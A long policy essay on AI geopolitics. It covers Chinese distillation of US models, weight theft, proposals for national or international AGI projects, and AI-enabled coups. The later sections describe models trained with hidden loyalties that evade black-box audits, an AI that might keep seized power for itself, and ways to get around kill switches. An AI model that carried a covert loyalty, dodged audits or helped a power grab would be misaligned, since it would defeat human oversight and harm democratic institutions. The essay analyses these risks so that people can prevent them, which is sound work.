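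On 8 September the American government made the accusation itself, in an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, its civilian cyber security agency. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named those four companies along with StepFun and Z.AI. It said the six had used resellers to hide where their requests came from, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

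Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied the next day that China's progress came from its own scientific work and from open cooperation. She asked the United States to stop making false accusations and to cooperate, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Her reported answer did not address the fake accounts.

Large-scale distillation very probably happened, because American developers can count the requests on their own servers. But these counts do not show how much the exchanges improved Chinese models, and some of the traffic came from customers whose questions DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed on. Anthropic also competes with these firms and was preparing to sell shares when it published its September report. The figures are not enough to support the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development.

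Existing American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation on this scale, as Fortune (2026) noted in June, so developers have to provide most of the defence. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' advice, which includes checking customers' identities, watching for accounts that run day and night, and quietly giving suspects worse answers, though this last measure will sometimes hurt an honest customer. Limiting a model to a few trusted partners works better because outsiders then have few answers to copy, but the protection ends when the model goes on sale.

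### Stealing the weights

At one byte per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take under four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it would have more than eighteen days to notice the transfer, but the limit would not stop an employee from copying the model onto a drive.

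Sharing weights with approved users adds to the risk. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week.

A stolen model is less useful to a rival for building the next one. To keep up, the rival still needs its own industry or another theft, as the Soviet Union did after Fuchs passed it the bomb design.

### What a four-month lead can achieve

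Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Trusted partners can repair 2,000 a month, and a Chinese developer publishes an equally good model four months later. If R is the length of the restriction, L is the rival's delay and d is the time before partners get the model, the partners' head start in months is:

T = min(R, L) − d

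The number of repairs before attackers catch up is 2,000 × T.

| Situation | Head start | Flaws left when attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month restriction, partners start at once | 4 months | 2,000 |
| The government keeps the model to itself for the first month | 3 months | 4,000 |
| Distillation cuts the rival's delay to three months | 3 months | 4,000 |
| A thief publishes the weights after one month | 1 month | 8,000 |
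| Twelve-month restriction, partners start at once | 4 months | 2,000 |

The last row shows why a longer restriction may add nothing. From May onwards, attackers can use the Chinese model, and American businesses without access to the restricted model must use the Chinese one too or go without. The second row shows the downside of the 30 days that Trump's executive order offers the government before other partners get a model.

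Four months is long enough to repair a lot of software or test a model's safeguards properly. It is far too short to replace the world's encryption, a job officials hope to finish by 2031, and probably too short for Congress to write a good law.

A series of short restrictions can still give some people a lasting advantage. If the same agencies and companies get each new model four months early, they stay four months ahead of everyone else, even though no single model remains exclusive. Their lead could also grow if they use each model to build the next.

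### What chips and hosting can still control

Chip controls can lengthen the rival's delay. American-led restrictions keep China from buying the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them (KSL, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). A shortage of chips limits how large a model Chinese developers can train, how many customers they can serve, and how much use they can make of a model they have stolen.

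This advantage may shrink as China makes more of its own chips. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that Chinese makers have 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market. Developers can also combine different makers' chips in one training run. If Beijing is turning down H200s, it is accepting slower progress now so that Washington has less power over it later. Export controls cannot remove chips already in China, and Chinese firms may be able to rent others in foreign data centres.

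Governments can also restrict models through the companies that host them, because most customers would rather rent access to a model than run it themselves. Z.AI sells access to its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The US government could try to make Amazon stop offering the models, which would inconvenience many customers, but anyone with the weights and enough hardware could keep running them.

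Both controls therefore work best against large users. A criminal gang searching one bank's software for flaws may need only one running copy of an open model, which officials have little chance of finding. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a million officials would need entire data centres, which are much harder to hide and supply.

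## Proposals for a state-led or shared AI project

The American and Chinese governments both steer AI developers they do not own. Since 2024, several writers and politicians have proposed changing the ownership. Under these proposals, a state could run the most capable system, share it with allies, protect a private company whose shares anyone can buy, or take partial ownership of existing companies.

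Most of these proposals concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. AGI would be an extreme case of early powerful AI. Many of their proponents also take seriously the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, recursive self-improvement so fast that the first to achieve it soon leaves everyone else far behind. The first owner's rules would then matter a great deal, because perhaps nobody else would be strong enough to change them later.

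| Design | Who owns the system | Who decides on its use | Who is kept out | What limits the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | A joint venture of companies and one government | The government | Other states, except chosen allies | Congress, courts, officials who refuse illegal orders |
| Allied consortium | Member states and investors | Members, by weighted vote | States that keep training their own frontier models | Voting rules, split weights, kill switches |
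| Open investment | Shareholders worldwide | The company, under the host government's rules | People with no money to invest | The company and the government limit each other |
| Public equity | Existing shareholders and a public fund | Company boards, perhaps with public directors | The public in other countries | Public votes, if the shares carry any, and ordinary regulation |

### A single national project

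In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a national effort he calls The Project, in which the leading American developers would merge, more or less voluntarily, and enter a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and as of early December 2026 the companies had not merged.

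Aschenbrenner's main argument is that AI far more capable than people will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies put such weapons under elected governments. The American armed forces could already overthrow the government, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent this. He trusts these safeguards more than anything a company could devise. He points out that the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within a week because nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

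But The Project would build a system that might do the officers' work, in which case their refusal would matter much less. Aschenbrenner does want more oversight than the Manhattan Project had. He suggests that the Senate confirm senior officials and admits that hardly anyone has worked out the other checks.

He also expects private companies to develop civilian uses once the danger has passed, as Boeing built bombers for the air force before it used the technology in airliners. But AI developers already have civilian customers, so the Project would have to take computing power away from them or find a great deal more.

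### A consortium of allied states

Forethought, a research organisation, would prefer to put several governments in charge. It bases its proposal on Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite network from the 1960s onwards and gave countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose companies are essential to the chip industry. They would hire one or more existing developers. No member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the consortium's approval. This limit is ten times the threshold in China's draft export controls.

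The United States would own 52 per cent of the consortium and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that followed the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

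The founders' agreement is the more important condition. Companies could buy shares in the last 23 per cent, but those shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting percentage points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone unless the treaty capped its votes. It would still need the agreement of five of the other eight founders.

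Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of each founding country could switch them off. Each founding country would also hold an encrypted part of the weights, and two-thirds of the countries would have to agree before anyone could combine the parts. Both measures guard against an American takeover of the finished system, but imperfectly. American engineers would have physical access to half of the data centres and might manage to disconnect the switches. The weights have to be complete wherever the model is running, so splitting them protects a stored copy better than a running one.

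Non-members that stopped training frontier models would receive part of the profits, cheap access to approved models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. China could join, but not as a founder. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

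Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains the preference for governments over companies. A government could use its army to take over a company with a dominant AI, but a government with a dominant AI would have nobody above it and might in effect govern the world. If several democracies shared control, the others could resist one that turned authoritarian. The founding treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

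American consent is the main obstacle, because the United States might get AGI first without sharing it. Allies could offer money, researchers and priority access to chips. They could also make threats. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to stop selling the machines that make the most advanced chips. This threat is more credible than one of force, but the machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate. Forethought concedes that such demands look unlikely today and would become realistic only if governments believed AGI was close. By then they might have little time to negotiate a treaty.

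### A company whose shares anyone can buy

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI to one or more private companies, letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and making it hard for the host government to seize the companies.

Every share would carry the same right to profits, but the number of votes would depend on its class. In Bostrom's illustration a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has 1,000. Anyone in the world might be able to buy class A. The company could restrict B and C to citizens of countries that accepted rules for responsible AI, and allot C to its founders and other key parties. Suppose it issues a million shares and pays out $100 billion in profit:

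| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Profit received | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1 | $90 billion | 7.6% |
| B | 90,000 | 10 | $9 billion | 7.6% |
| C | 10,000 | 1,000 | $1 billion | 84.7% |

Class C shareholders get one per cent of the profits but control the company. A foreign government that bought a fifth of all the shares, all of them class A, would collect $20 billion and cast 1.7 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread both profits and votes widely. But founders have little reason to give up votes, so a company could easily spread the profits as he proposes without spreading control.

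Investors would also have to believe that the host government, most likely the American one, will not take the company from them. Bostrom suggests public pledges, treaties, foreign holding companies and data centres in several countries. His more unusual suggestion is to give each country in a group a cryptographic key. The data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending messages signed with their keys, so stopping them would take, say, two-thirds of the group.

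Bostrom expects wealthy and powerful shareholders to oppose any seizure because they would lose money. They would also have reason to oppose safety rules that cut the company's profits. Bostrom leaves such rules to the host government, which could still block a product or halt development. He thinks it healthy for the company and the government to limit each other. These mutual limits will work less well if many officials and legislators own shares.

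Bostrom argues that his plan is also fairer than a national project. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because nearly 96 per cent of the world's people would have none. This argument is reasonable for profits but much weaker for control, because his figure for share ownership does not account for how many votes each share carries.

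The American industry moved some way towards this model in November 2026, when the public became able to buy Anthropic's shares. The government has not given the assurances Bostrom wants. When it cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June, a foreign investor could have kept a claim on Anthropic's profits but not used the model. Bostrom expects such export limits and accepts that China would continue building its own AI. He hopes that owning shares would make rivals somewhat less desperate to win.

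### Public shares in existing companies

On 18 June 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the American public half of the country's largest AI companies through a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares. He estimates that this would create a public fund worth about $7 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). A large company with other businesses would first have to separate its AI operations, so that the public got a share of the AI part (Quartz, 2026).

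The bill would give the public control as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the government would use its voting shares and equal representation on each company's board to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, seven commissioners to represent the public's interest.

OpenAI has suggested something much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that the company was in very preliminary talks in July about giving the government a 5 per cent stake, which would have been worth nearly $43 billion. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, Altman wanted every American AI developer to put the same percentage into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil. Creating the fund would probably take an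 act of Congress.

President Trump said on 5 June that the public could receive "pieces" of AI companies (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). He also claimed to have spoken to all the leading companies, but NOTUS's *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had not yet discussed the idea. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* reports that in October Trump said he might consider deals with OpenAI and Anthropic but ruled out nationalising the leading developers.

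The model for such deals is the government's purchase of nearly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The government got no board seat, but it got the right to buy another 5 per cent if Intel gave up majority control of its factories. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whose analyst complains that Congress never approved the strategy. Earlier administrations bought into companies mainly during wars and crises, as in the financial crisis of 2008, when the government rescued car makers and banks and later sold the shares.

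### The arguments for and against public ownership

Sanders argues that the public has already contributed to AI because developers trained their models on books, code, art and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without paying for them. Shares in AI companies would also bring in wealth sooner than a tax on profits, since a fast-growing company can reinvest all its earnings and report no profit for years. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, citizens with a share in the companies will have some income that does not depend on their jobs.

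The public also bears the risk. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If people inside the companies believe this, it is hard to justify letting a few executives decide how fast to proceed. Directors can see a company's plans before there is a product for regulators to forbid. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, recalls that Congress turned down Henry Ford's bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River in the 1920s. It later set up a public authority there that brought electricity to much of the region.

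Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of state ownership, including small stakes. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will be useful, and that competition reveals this by letting many companies try. When the state owns part of a company, officials have a reason to protect it from competitors. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who in the late 1970s ran the board that regulated American airline routes and fares. Kahn found the board so devoted to protecting existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

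Thierer's argument about speech matters more for the distribution of power. People increasingly learn about the world through AI models, and a government with influence over the developers could shape the models' output about itself. The Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and the head of the broadcasting regulator has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar power over an AI company could influence its models by raising a concern at a board meeting, without openly censoring anyone.

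He is less convincing when he treats a 5 per cent stake and full nationalisation as versions of the same thing. The federal government already takes 21 per cent of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a large financial interest in the whole industry. A stake would tie that interest to particular companies. If delaying a new model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent holder would lose about $4 billion and a 50 per cent holder about $43 billion, so a government that held half of OpenAI would find it much harder to order the delay.

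Rejecting public shares would still leave the government with influence, since the White House gained its influence over model releases in 2026 without owning any. Sanders's bill would at least put some of that influence under known rules. But seven presidential nominees would exercise it, and a president whose party controlled the Senate could probably choose loyal ones. Nonvoting shares, which Kim mentions among current proposals, would divide the money while giving officials less control over model outputs. Regulators would then have to deal with safety, as Thierer prefers.

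### One project or several

The national project and the consortium would each replace several Western developers with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with a lot of uncertainty, that this would probably not be an improvement.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could pause to test a system without losing customers to another company. A law that made all companies wait could provide some of the same benefit. Competition also does some good, because developers look for faults in each other's systems and try to appear more responsible than their rivals.

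The effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and pooling every American company's chips would extend the lead to twelve. The project could then spend an extra six months on safety and keep its original lead. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off American chip supplies. Large government projects also tend to be slow. If these effects brought the lead back to six months, the United States would have given up competition at home without gaining any extra time for safety.

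Merging five AI companies into one project could help or hurt security. The government could protect one project better than five companies, and a thief would have fewer places to attack. But the project would be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services would put more effort into stealing from it. It could also end up with as many buildings and employees as the five companies have now, each a possible way in for a spy. The US government could instead require every company to meet military security standards, which would cost more but would not require a merger.

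Forethought worries mainly that a single project would concentrate power. Nobody outside the project would have the expertise to notice if it was hiding something, and nobody else could sell customers a comparable system. Several companies could adapt the project's model and compete to sell it, but the government that allowed this could later forbid it. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be. The Fable 5 jailbreak lends some support to the point about outside expertise, since another developer, reportedly Amazon, found it. However, Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so it was not purely a rival.

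By 2026 Forethought tentatively favoured the international project. This is consistent with the earlier analysis if member governments can replace competing companies as a check. But those governments would get most of their information about the project from the project itself, whereas a competing developer can compare the project's claims with its own experience of building similar systems.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the project

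In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states would try to stop any rival that sought to dominate the world with AI. They would first spy on the project, then sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort might bomb its data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, each would be afraid to try for dominance. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

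On this view, an American national project would be dangerous even if it were well run, because China could see a huge data centre in the desert from space and would assume it was military. Forethought also expects excluded countries to consider theft or attack, so its proposed consortium would offer them profits and guarantees. The Soviet response to the Baruch Plan suggests that these measures might not satisfy a state that valued its independence more than money.

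Critics of the theory doubt that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and there is no agreed point at which a rival has gone too far. China might attack too early because it misread an ordinary training run, or wait until the system could defend itself. A new training method might also give one side the lead without any change visible to satellites. Sabotage may achieve little, since a developer keeps copies of its work and can start again elsewhere.

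Bombing an American data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power, so the threat is hard to believe unless a rival thinks it is about to lose everything. Quiet sabotage is much more plausible, because the attacker can deny it and the victim may not know why a training run failed. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect cyberattacks on any leading project, public or private, but less reason to expect that fear of sabotage would stop anyone from building AGI. A single project may be easier to disrupt than several companies, because an attacker has to succeed only once.

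### What a government could actually seize

The American government would have to pay for any company it nationalised, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property taken for public use. At their reported values in mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would have cost about $1.75 trillion, more than a year's defence spending. Sanders's bill avoids this cost by calling the transfer a tax. Shareholders would sue, and could argue that the transfer is really a seizure, or that it is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population.

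The Supreme Court's ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* would also make it harder for a president to act alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not interrupt arms production. The companies sued, and in June the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. No law allowed the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947. In a separate opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes.

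The Supreme Court's 1952 ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills would not stop Congress from authorising a takeover of AI companies. It would also help an AI developer less than it helped the steel companies. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, but the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court's decision almost five weeks later. Truman then returned them, and the companies had lost little. Officials who held an AI company for eight weeks could copy its model's weights, and the company would not regain exclusive control of the model when it was returned.

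The steel mills also had workers who did the same job whoever was in charge, whereas AI developers depend on a few hundred researchers who have many other job offers. Aschenbrenner expects the core researchers to accept constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Secrecy rules can stop them from sharing what they know, but the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, generally prevents the government from forcing them to stay in their jobs. Some would refuse to work for a project that served one government, and Forethought counts avoiding this problem as an advantage of its proposed consortium.

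Researchers' power to refuse to cooperate with a government takeover may not last. Aschenbrenner thinks AI will have automated most of the work at the leading companies by the most critical period. A government that waited until then to seize a company would have much less reason to care whether its researchers approved.

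## How a small group could use a restricted AI to seize power

AI good enough to replace a developer's researchers could probably replace many soldiers and officials too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this would let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They are concerned with "humans using AI to stage a coup" (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) rather than an AI taking power for itself. They worry about heads of state, senior officials and executives of AI companies. A state restriction that keeps powerful AI away from outsiders does nothing to stop these insiders and may help them.

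### Three ways to do without other people

Many soldiers and officials might refuse to help a president ignore an election result. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed only him, he would no longer need their help. This would not require secrecy. Every army wants equipment that obeys its commanders, so a defence ministry could buy thousands of autonomous vehicles without ever deciding what they should do if the commander-in-chief gives an illegal order. A defence minister or intelligence chief could exploit the same gap in the systems under his command.

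An AI company's chief executive has no legal authority over an army, but the army may use his company's models. He could train a model with a *hidden loyalty*, so that it works normally for its users while secretly serving him. Today, several engineers would have to help him or ignore what he was doing. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a model with a hidden loyalty could help train its successors to have the same loyalty, and fewer people would have a chance to notice.

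*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use a system far better than human experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design before anyone else can. They could use it to seize power even if the software isn't disloyal. Much of what they did with it could be legal, such as winning arguments and getting allies into important jobs. They might break the law only at the end, when few people could still stop them. A head of state could get this access by restricting a model to his own staff, an official by running the restricted programme, and an executive by not releasing the model.

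| Risk factor | Who could best exploit it | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state or defence minister | The armed forces and agencies rely on AI that acts without people |
| Hidden loyalty | A company executive | A model can keep its aim secret through testing, and the state uses it for important work |
| Exclusive access | Whoever decides who may use the best model | One group gets a large lead over everyone else in the country |

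Exclusive access comes closest to existing today. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a May 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's model reduced the number of people needed to disrupt important computer systems during a political crisis.

### Moscow in 1991 and Santiago in 1973

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from President Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they had confined to his holiday home in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building, and thousands of people gathered outside to protect him.

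The plotters of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union gave up on 21 August. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit had declined to storm the Russian parliament building, the head of the air force had opposed the coup, the commander of the airborne troops had kept in touch with Yeltsin, and a few tank crews had changed sides. AI systems that obeyed the defence minister, who was one of the plotters, would have done none of these things. But the plotters also failed to arrest Yeltsin at the start, and they lost their nerve after three young men died in the streets. A more obedient army would not have made them more competent or more willing to kill.

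The Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973, ending 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the coup as a precedent for a takeover by AI and points out that Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote six months earlier, up from 36 per cent in 1970. This support did not protect him once the military turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted seventeen years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands.

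Before the 1973 coup against Salvador Allende in Chile, the plotters had to overcome opposition from soldiers who would have refused to take part. René Schneider, the army's commander, insisted that it stay out of politics, and a group trying to kidnap him killed him in October 1970. His successor, Carlos Prats, took the same view and put down a revolt by a tank regiment in June 1973. He resigned in August after losing the support of his generals, and Augusto Pinochet replaced him. The navy arrested sailors who opposed a coup. This resistance delayed Allende's opponents by nearly three years, though it didn't save him. AI might let future plotters avoid such a delay.

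### What the data on coups show

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet attempt counts as a failure. Attempts have become less common since the 1960s but have not stopped, and Powell and Thyne provisionally added one in Niger on 29 August 2026.

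The success rate of coups depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 per cent. Counting the 281 conspiracies on its list as failed attempts would lower the rate to 41 per cent.

On either count, the chance that soldiers will refuse is a poor defence once a coup has begun. It may work better as a deterrent. Only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded took place in Europe, although Europe's wealth and long-established governments probably explain some of that.

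Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate says little about how well a government can resist, because plotters choose when to act. In a simple version of this argument, winning is worth B to the plotters and losing costs them C. They should move once their chance of success, p, passes this threshold:

p = C / (B + C)

If B and C are about equal, the threshold is one half. The observed success rate will then be near one half whether a country's defences are strong or weak, because strong defences mostly reduce the number of attempts. AI that made coups easier might therefore barely change the success rate but lead to attempts in countries where nobody now thinks a coup is worth the risk. A long record without coups would be weak evidence that such a country is safe.

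The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied what happens once a coup begins, using attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains his conclusion that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each officer wants to do what the others are doing. Plotters win by convincing the officers that almost everyone has already joined. According to Australian Outlook, Singh also found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because other officers find them easier to believe. Capozza reports that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often.

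These findings suggest a more precise version of Davidson and colleagues' premise, which is that a coup needs few active participants but also needs many armed people to stand aside. Those people hesitate because they don't know which side the others will take. AI systems under a single command would not wait to find out. Replacing part of an army with these systems might be enough if it convinced the remaining soldiers that resistance was hopeless.

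Powell and Thyne's data also leave out *self-coups*, the kind of coup that matters most here. In a self-coup, a leader who took office legally keeps or expands his power illegally, as a president with loyal AI might do. Researchers have counted about 148 attempts between 1946 and 2022, 38 of them in democracies, and the successful ones seem to be those the army supports. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators voted within hours to end martial law, and one commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out.

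### Reasons to doubt the scenario

There is a serious possibility that restricted AI will cause no dramatic shift in power. Forethought, which published the coup analysis, accepts that bottlenecks may slow AI progress, competitors may soon catch up, and governments may adapt without much difficulty.

Even a very capable model cannot hold a government building by itself. As long as people carry the weapons, an AI company executive attempting a coup would have to win them over, which makes such a coup very unlikely for now. Coups have often succeeded with few troops, but only because many other armed people went along. This obstacle is smaller for a head of state, who already commands an army. It will also shrink for everyone else as armies buy autonomous weapons, because a group with enough hacking ability might disable some of them or take them over.

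Plotters need a lead in AI only while they act, and the 1991 Soviet coup lasted three days. A lead of a few months could therefore be enough. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, courts, opposition parties and journalists would soon have something nearly as good, but possibly too late to stop a coup. Equally capable AI in a foreign country would not protect the constitution at home. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that a country with a big lead and AI advanced enough for a coup could probably also end the international race, but accepted that this would not work if the race was close.

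Plotters also take a risk by relying on AI. According to another comment in the same discussion, they would have to trust the system while it seized power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it under control. If its aims differed from theirs, it might keep the power for itself. That risk could deter a cautious leader, but someone who expects to go to prison after losing an election may accept it.

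Institutions may not be able to stop a small group from seizing power. South Korea's parliament was able to respond because soldiers hesitated, and courts also rely on other people to enforce their rulings. A company's board may be no stronger. Forethought thinks a chief executive with sufficiently advanced AI could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it.

Public opinion is an uncertain defence against a seizure of power. Good Authority's reviewer predicted that another coup in Lesotho was unlikely because polls showed that its people overwhelmingly rejected military rule, but later admitted that such polls were a poor guide. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries Forethought considers most likely to join an international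 AI project, which still leaves many potential supporters.

These objections make a sudden coup in the next year or two look improbable in a country whose army is still mostly human. They are much weaker for a country that has already automated much of its army and civil service. Institutions therefore have the best chance of preventing such a coup if they set the rules before that automation happens.

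### Why restriction cuts both ways

The *Mythos* essay credits Anthropic's restricted release with giving defenders a head start, but objects that a private company decided, by its own criteria, whose systems deserved protection. The White House had reportedly taken over many of these decisions by July, which partly addresses the objection but puts them in the hands of the branch of government that also commands the army.

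A smaller circle also means fewer witnesses. Suppose that each person who knows about an illegal plan has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The probability that n people keep the secret is then 0.99ⁿ:

| People who know | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |

People influence one another, so one leak may encourage more, or fear may silence a whole office. Even so, a plan that needs ten people is far more likely to stay secret than one that needs a thousand. A security officer worried about spies wants as few people as possible to have access to a powerful model, but that would also make it easier for a president to misuse the model in secret, so a legislator worried about the president has good reason to want more people to have access.

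The Center for American Progress gives an example of abuse that would require no force, in which one party gets early access to a model before an election. The administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The favoured party could fix its own computer systems while its opponent's stayed exposed, and use the model to study voters and plan its campaign. Four months of early access would cover most of a general election campaign, and the other party might not find out until it was over.

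The think tank gives no evidence that this has happened. It is a liberal organisation with its own reasons to distrust this president, but the example works equally well with the parties reversed. The think tank also imagines a president who blocks one company's model while allowing a competitor in which his family has invested to release its own.

Unfair early access could lead to a coup, even though it isn't one itself and may not even be illegal, because the winner of the election would control the armed forces and decide who gets the next model. Disclosure is the condition, among those the think tank wants Congress to attach to any restriction, that would help most before an election, since a lawsuit could easily outlast the campaign. A rule that neither party gets a model before the other would have almost no downside.

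### AI that follows the law

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models to refuse to help anyone, including the head of state and the developer's own executives, seize power illegally. Someone would have to write this rule, test it in realistic situations, and stop whoever holds the weights from later training it out of the models.

The model would also need a way to handle disputes about the law. If the president and the legislature each claim the constitution supports them, it could obey one of them, wait for a court or refuse both. Refusing both seems safest for a system that controls weapons, unless a foreign enemy is attacking. A rule based on the law also offers little protection against a leader who changes the law first. In March 1933 Germany's parliament, with many of its members under arrest or intimidated, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws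 without it.

Training AI to refuse illegal orders faces a legal problem in the United States, because the appeals court that upheld Anthropic's exclusion treated trained-in refusals as a form of manipulation. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" still allows a model to refuse clearly illegal orders. Congress could require such refusals in all military AI, so that no company would risk being blacklisted for including them.

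### Audits for hidden loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested how easily auditors could find a hidden loyalty. The researchers trained small open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when a user already held extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. The models encouraged such acts in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations and almost never did so for a different politician.

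The auditors could prompt the models but not look inside them. No method revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best of the five standard prompting techniques worked only 17 per cent of the time. The auditors tried each technique only thirty times per model, too few to rule out a small success rate, but conversation alone is unlikely to reveal an unknown beneficiary.

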